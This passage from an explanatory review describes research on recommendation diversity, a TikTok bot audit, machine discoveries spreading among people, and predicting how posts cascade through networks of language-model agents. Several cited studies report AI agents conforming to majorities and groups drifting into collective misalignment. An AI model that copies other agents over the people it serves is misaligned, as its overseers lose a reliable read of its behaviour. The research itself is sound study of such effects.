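| Abortion (4 types) | 5% | 0.03 | 12% | 9% |
| Abortion (4 types) | 10% | 0.07 | 28% | 21% |
| Gun control (5 types) | 5% | 0.025 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Gun control (5 types) | 10% | 0.04 | 20% | 16% |

The actual losses are roughly half the theoretical maximum, but the guarantees are modest. With a 10 per cent loss, users in the abortion data would see at least 7 tweets of each type for every 100 the platform inserts.

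The larger weakness is that one type can include both sides of a debate. In the abortion data, the hashtags "prolife" and "prochoice" belong to the same type. A user could therefore see every type of tweet without seeing the other side's arguments, so the results provide little evidence about echo chambers, which motivated the study. Baumann and colleagues also leave out the tweets that users write themselves, and note that researchers still disagree about whether more diverse feeds reduce polarization.

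Field experiments suggest that the trade-off is real but depends on what the platform diversifies. Holtz and colleagues (2020) tested personalized podcast recommendations on Spotify in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Personalization increased listening by 28.9 per cent and made each person's listening 11.5 per cent less diverse, while diversity across all users rose by 6 per cent. This looks more like the Tower of Babel than a uniform culture. A more recent study on the social network Bluesky, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), found that a feed more varied in extremity exposed people to less toxic content without spoiling their experience.

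### How quickly TikTok adapts

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) replaced users with bots whose interests never changed, because real users and their feeds influence each other. Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 bots with US locations on TikTok's "For You" feed. Some bots were interested in gaming, some in food and some in both. Each watched about 3,000 videos over roughly a week.

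The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify every video by whether its description and hashtags matched the bot's interest. If they did, the bot liked the video, watched it again and followed its creator. If not, the bot moved on after 5 to 10 per cent of the video. The bots went through 128,148 videos, and the researchers analysed the 112,610 that had descriptions and hashtags.

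| Bot's interest | Matching videos | Videos watched before the increase began |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 67.4% | 65.7 |
| Food | 52.3% | 140 |
| Gaming and food | 67.2% | 93.2 |

Most bots received markedly more videos matching their interests within their first 200 videos, about an hour and a half of viewing. Bots with both interests received more gaming videos than food videos, 49 per cent against 18 per cent. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be easier for TikTok to classify, more plentiful or more engaging, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

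Measuring how strongly TikTok amplifies an interest requires knowing what it shows users without that interest. The researchers tried to run bots with no interests, but TikTok detected and removed them, so they compared bots with different interests instead. In the first five gaming runs, for example, only 2.3 to 3.6 per cent of videos were about food, compared with 52.3 per cent for the food bots. This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because gaming videos filled more than half of the gaming bots' feeds. Even among the remaining videos, only about 6 to 8 per cent were about food.

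Even for bots interested only in gaming, about a third of the videos in the feed were still unrelated to it. After the increase, the next video was about gaming 68.4 per cent of the time following a gaming video and 67 per cent of the time following an unrelated one, so knowing the type of one video was almost no help in predicting the next.

Bots that saw more matching videos came across fewer new hashtags. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming, −0.8 for food and −0.71 for both. The researchers interpret this as a possible downside of personalization, but part of the correlation follows from their method. They used hashtags to identify the topic, and videos on one topic tend to share hashtags, so a feed with more gaming videos would contain more repeated hashtags.

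The bots' interests were also unusually easy to infer, because they liked every matching video and followed its creator. TikTok's algorithm may take longer to identify a real person's interests. The study covered only two harmless topics, and the researchers call for similar tests with political content. Since the bots could not change their minds, the results show how the algorithm responds to users but not how its recommendations affect their views, which is what matters for polarization.

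### Do people keep what machines discover?

Others at Rahwan's centre and their collaborators ran the most direct test of the framework. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people would keep using a machine's strategy after the machine was gone. Baumann is not an author of the study, but it shares four authors with "Machine culture".

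They recruited 1,155 people online for a game in which players make ten moves through a network and win or lose points with each. Taking the best immediate reward every time earns at most 2,000 points. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 points can then reach moves worth 400 and earn up to 2,650. People dislike early losses, so they rarely find this strategy. A learning algorithm found it after a few minutes of training.

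The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, people in the next generation always learned it, and it survived to the last generation in 9 of these 15 populations. In each generation after the machines, between 30 and 50 per cent of people could also describe the strategy in writing, so they had understood it as well as copied it.

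This is better evidence than the history of Go, because the researchers assigned people at random and had all-human populations for comparison. It also improves on an earlier experiment from the same centre, in which people copied an AI's solutions but later learners did not adopt them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. But the lead of the populations that had started with machines shrank from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the fourth. The researchers describe the strategy as "permanently" preserved in the nine populations, but this refers to four generations within a single experiment.

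Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts only if people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. They designed the game to meet these conditions after pilot versions had turned out too easy or too hard. The experiment therefore shows that machines can change human culture in this way, but not how often they do. The third condition may be the hardest to meet outside the laboratory, because few people who take advice from a chatbot have a score to judge it by. In the experiment, players choosing whom to learn from could see the average score of each of the five candidates. In the researchers' simulations, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners chose a candidate at random.

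### Machines as creators or as social technologies

A rival view is that AI resembles earlier inventions for organizing knowledge. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI affects language, summarizes the version by Farrell and colleagues (2025), who see large models as cultural and social technologies like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. In this view, a chatbot is a new way for people to use what other people know.

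The two accounts agree on much. *Machine Culture* also compares AI with writing and the printing press, and describes language models as models of human culture that help pass it on. Both treat AI's effect on society as a matter of who learns what from whom. The model by Czaplicka and her co-authors would fit either account, because its algorithm only redistributes what people have invented.

They differ on where new ideas come from. Printing presses don't invent anything, but AlphaGo Zero found strategies without studying any human games. Markets are a closer comparison, since they produce prices that no individual worked out. They disagree partly because they use different examples. Farrell and colleagues write about large models, and in 2023 Brinkmann, Baumann and their co-authors themselves contrasted AlphaGo with language models, which they described as mainly reproducing human culture.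 They also noted that developers were starting to combine the two approaches by training language models through trial and error. The comparison with a printing press fits a model less well the more it learns this way.

Other researchers have started to use the framework. *Technohybridism* applies it to language, treating AI-generated wording as a new source of variation from which people and institutions select, and proposes a way to separate the changes that machines cause from those that would have happened anyway. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) make machine culture one of six research directions for physicists who study society. Leibo and Rahwan, who both worked on this paper, also co-wrote the original article, so it is not an independent endorsement. The paper still lists the effect of algorithmic curation on cultural diversity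 as an open question, and suggests modelling different recommendation goals and running experiments that compare engagement and diversity on real platforms.

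## Predicting how networks of AI agents behave

The Max Planck studies dealt with algorithms that people use. In their November 2026 paper, Baumann and Starnini study populations made up only of AI agents and ask whether tests of a single agent can predict what a whole network will do. They chose information cascades, in which a post spreads as agents respond to contacts who have already shared it. If people let agents post for them, whether a post goes viral will depend on how the agents react to one another, so testing one agent's choice isn't enough. Physicists also have a mature theory of cascades, so if a prediction fails, the likely cause is the measurement of the agents rather than the theory.

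### The simulated networks

Each simulation has 1,000 agents on one of three kinds of network. Two are Erdős–Rényi networks, which link agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in the sparse version and five in the denser one. In the third, a Barabási–Albert network, agents join one at a time and each links to three existing agents, favoring well-connected ones. Agents in this network average close to six contacts, but a few hubs have up to 155.

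The four posts are "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". The agents run on mistral:7b, a small language model that anyone can download. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement, and presents the *m* of its *k* contacts who shared the post as supporters of it.

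Some randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. In each round, every agent that has not yet shared the post decides again if another of its contacts has shared it. The cascade ends when a round adds no sharers. Baumann and Starnini call it global if it reaches at least half the agents. On the denser Erdős–Rényi network, a global cascade required about 6 per cent of agents as seeds for the gun post and 21 per cent for "Migration must be stopped".

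### From one agent's answers to a cascade

The response function *f*(*m*,*k*) is the probability that an agent says yes on each occasion when *m* of its *k* contacts are already sharers. Baumann and Starnini measured it with 200 queries for each combination of *m* and *k*, covering 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155.

Traditional models of cascades assume that people act once a fixed fraction, or a fixed number, of their contacts have acted. The agents followed neither rule. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The table shows how many contacts had to share a post for an agent to have a 50% chance of sharing it.

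| Contacts (*k*) | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

One possible reason is the prompt. For a user trying to maximize engagement, 20 supporters are better evidence of a popular post than 2. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

An agent can also have several chances to share, because it decides again whenever another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

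*F*<sub>eff</sub>(*m*,*k*) = 1 − ∏<sub>j=1…m</sub> (1 − *f*(*j*,*k*)),

where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Take an agent with three contacts and invented values of *f* of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. It declines the first time with probability 0.9, the first two times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and all three times with probability 0.63 × 0.2 = 0.126. *F*<sub>eff</sub> is therefore 0.1, then 0.37, then 0.874. Even small probabilities add up for agents with many contacts. With an invented 5 per cent chance at each exposure, an agent has a 64 per cent chance of having shared after 20 exposures.

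Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each decision is independent of earlier ones. That is true of agents without memory, but a person who has ignored a post 19 times will probably ignore it again.

The last step is a mean-field calculation by Gleeson and Cahalane, which finds *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared:

*q* = ρ<sub>0</sub> + (1 − ρ<sub>0</sub>) Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>*A*(*k*,*q*).

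The agent at the end of the link can have shared because it is a seed, which has probability ρ<sub>0</sub>, or because of its other contacts. *w*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that the link leads to an agent with *k* contacts, and *A*(*k*,*q*) is the average of *F*<sub>eff</sub> over the possible numbers of sharers among its other *k* − 1 contacts. One starts with *q* = 0, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new *q*, and repeats until *q* stops changing. At a tipping point, a slightly higher ρ<sub>0</sub> makes *q* settle at a much higher value. Once *f* is known, the calculation needs no further queries to the language model.

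### Why averaging over degree fails

Earlier studies usually measured one response and applied it to every agent. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, for example, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups where everyone sees everyone else. Baumann and Starnini tested this shortcut on their networks by averaging *f* over all the degrees (numbers of contacts) in a network. The averaged agent responds only to the fraction of its contacts that have shared.

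In most cases, the average overestimated how easily posts would spread. Well-connected agents share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, and the average gives each number of contacts equal weight, however few agents have that many. In the Barabási–Albert network, only 11 per cent of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94 per cent of the weight in the average. For "Migration must be limited", the averaged agent has a 50 per cent chance of sharing when 20 per cent of its contacts have shared. Agents with three to five contacts, who make up most of the network, reach that point at 37 to 46 per cent. A global cascade on this network took a seed of 4 to 13 per cent with the measured responses, but 1 per cent or less with the average.

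If every agent has the same number of contacts, there is no variation to average out, so the error is zero. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which each agent had seven contacts, then moved links step by step so that some agents gained contacts and others lost them. The average error in the predicted cascade size rose to between 17 and 30 percentage points, depending on the post.

The gun post on the sparse network is the one case where the average predicts too little spread. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared this post, the agent shares it with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. Most agents on the sparse network have few contacts, so the post can spread from one to the next without several of an agent's contacts having to share it first. The averaged response is only 0.45 and does not predict the resulting cascade, which jumps to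 about 73 per cent of agents at a seed of 1.6 per cent. On the denser networks, agents have more contacts and respond to all four posts in much the same way, so the average again predicts too much spread.

Because the error can go in either direction, no single correction factor can remove it. The error also grows near a tipping point. If each additional link to a sharer leads to 0.5 more such links on average, the total effect of a small change in the response is twice its direct effect. At 0.9 the total is ten times the direct effect, and at the tipping point, where the number reaches 1, it has no limit. Predictions of whether a post will take off are therefore the most sensitive to errors in measuring *f*.

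Counting every degree equally is a crude way to average, though, and overstates the shortcut's error. When Baumann and Starnini weighted each degree by how often a cascade reaches it, the mean error over all posts and networks fell from 14 to 7.6 percentage points. The error was still at least 4 points in every case, so the main conclusion holds. The evidence that the error grows with network inequality is weaker, because this happened in only 11 of 16 tests when they weighted degrees by how many agents have them.

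### How strong is the evidence?

The cascades predicted from *f*(*m*,*k*) closely matched those in the full simulations, where the language model made every decision. Baumann and Starnini point out that this is expected, because *f* describes such simple agents completely. The match shows that the calculation works, but the poor predictions without *k* are more informative.

However, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and its cascades on both Erdős–Rényi networks were closer to the averaged prediction than to the supposedly complete one. Baumann and Starnini don't explain why. Measurement error may contribute, since the outcome on a sparse network depends largely on a few values of *f*, each with a standard error of up to 0.035.

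The study used one small model, one prompt and artificial networks. Baumann and Starnini did not check whether the gun post would still stand out if they reworded it. If the model refused to take a position five times in a row, the program chose yes or no at random, so some of the measured responses may partly reflect these random choices.

Other models may also respond differently to the number of contacts. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that agents follow a majority less strongly in larger groups. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that three other models followed the majority about as strongly or slightly more strongly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. The results for people are mixed too. People seem to have adopted Skype once a certain fraction of their contacts used it, regardless of how many contacts they had, while well-connected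 Twitter users were less likely to share any given message because their attention was divided among more messages.

### Personas, memory and mixed models

Agents in real use have more detailed personas, remember past interactions, and may run on different models. Baumann and Starnini propose adding these features one at a time. The first step is to measure one response for each persona or model, and the next is to let the response depend on the agent's history. The process stops when prediction and simulation agree. Any difference that remains between the two at each step would show how predictable that agent design is.

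The measurements took about two million queries per post. That number grows with the square of the largest degree, so covering hubs with 1,550 contacts would take about 200 million. Measuring each persona separately would multiply the number again. To reduce the number of queries, researchers could skip some degrees and interpolate, but nobody knows whether the responses are regular enough for that.

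Simulating the network directly can take fewer queries. In a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 agents with about six contacts each, a cascade involves at most about 6,000 decisions, so two million queries would be enough for more than 300 full simulations. Measuring *f* makes sense if researchers can reuse it for many networks or apply it to one with millions of agents.

Baumann and Starnini suggest that developers could measure a model's responses before deployment and calculate how populations of its agents would behave, once researchers have tested such predictions on real social networks. Evaluators would have to test agents in the situations they will face in the network, including different numbers of contacts. The calculation could also show which agents to audit first, usually the hubs, and whether a platform should display the number of sharers, the fraction, or neither.

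Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied one of the harder cases, agents with memory, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Their agents met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 different memories, and the researchers recorded the model's choice probabilities for all of them. With these probabilities, mean-field theory predicted the outcomes in large populations. A single Llama agent with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This supports Baumann and Starnini's argument that agents need testing in context. However, if agents remembered ten meetings, the researchers would need probabilities for about 1.4 million possible memories.

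El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied agents with personas that exchanged written arguments, mostly in groups of 32. They fitted a version of the Ising model to records of the discussions instead of testing agents separately. The fitted model predicted an agent's next opinion with an accuracy of 75 to 86 per cent, where guessing scores 50. Given only the starting opinions, it scored 61 to 77 per cent over the whole discussion. It did about as well on a group that mixed two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But when the researchers reran a discussion with the same agents, question and network, it often ended differently. For agents like these, it is more realistic to predict how often each outcome occurs than to predict how one particular group will end up.

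Knowing how many contacts each agent has may also not be enough to predict how a network behaves. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues put agents that choose words on networks. For the words "young" and "old", some networks with fixed contacts produced a consensus that did not arise when everyone could meet everyone. When the researchers kept each agent's number of contacts the same but constantly changed who those contacts were, the consensus never formed. Baumann and Starnini want to extend their method to opinions that can change back and forth, where a theory that tracks only the number of contacts could miss effects like this.

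The closest thing to a test outside the laboratory came in mid-2026, when thousands of OpenAI's agents used small public wikis to help one another with a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that these agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each option was in what they could see. A page that took up a fifth of the recent edits got about a fifth of the choices. This looks like the fraction rule that failed for Baumann and Starnini, but here every agent saw the same list of recent edits, so there were no differences in degree to average over. The researchers also worked out the rule from the record afterwards, which is easier than predicting the outcome from tests of single agents.

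### Other work from Pennsylvania

Two other papers date at least partly from Baumann's time in Pennsylvania. The 2025 TikTok study lists both Max Planck and the University of Pennsylvania as Baumann's affiliations, so it spans his move. The review of opinion dynamics by Starnini and colleagues appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 2026. In its closing part, Starnini and colleagues distinguish between using language models as stand-ins for people and studying AI agents for their own sake, and warn that stand-ins can understate the differences between members of the same group. The cascade paper avoids this problem because it makes predictions only about AI agents.

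None of these three papers includes the behavioural experiments that Baumann's MindCORE biography lists among his aims.
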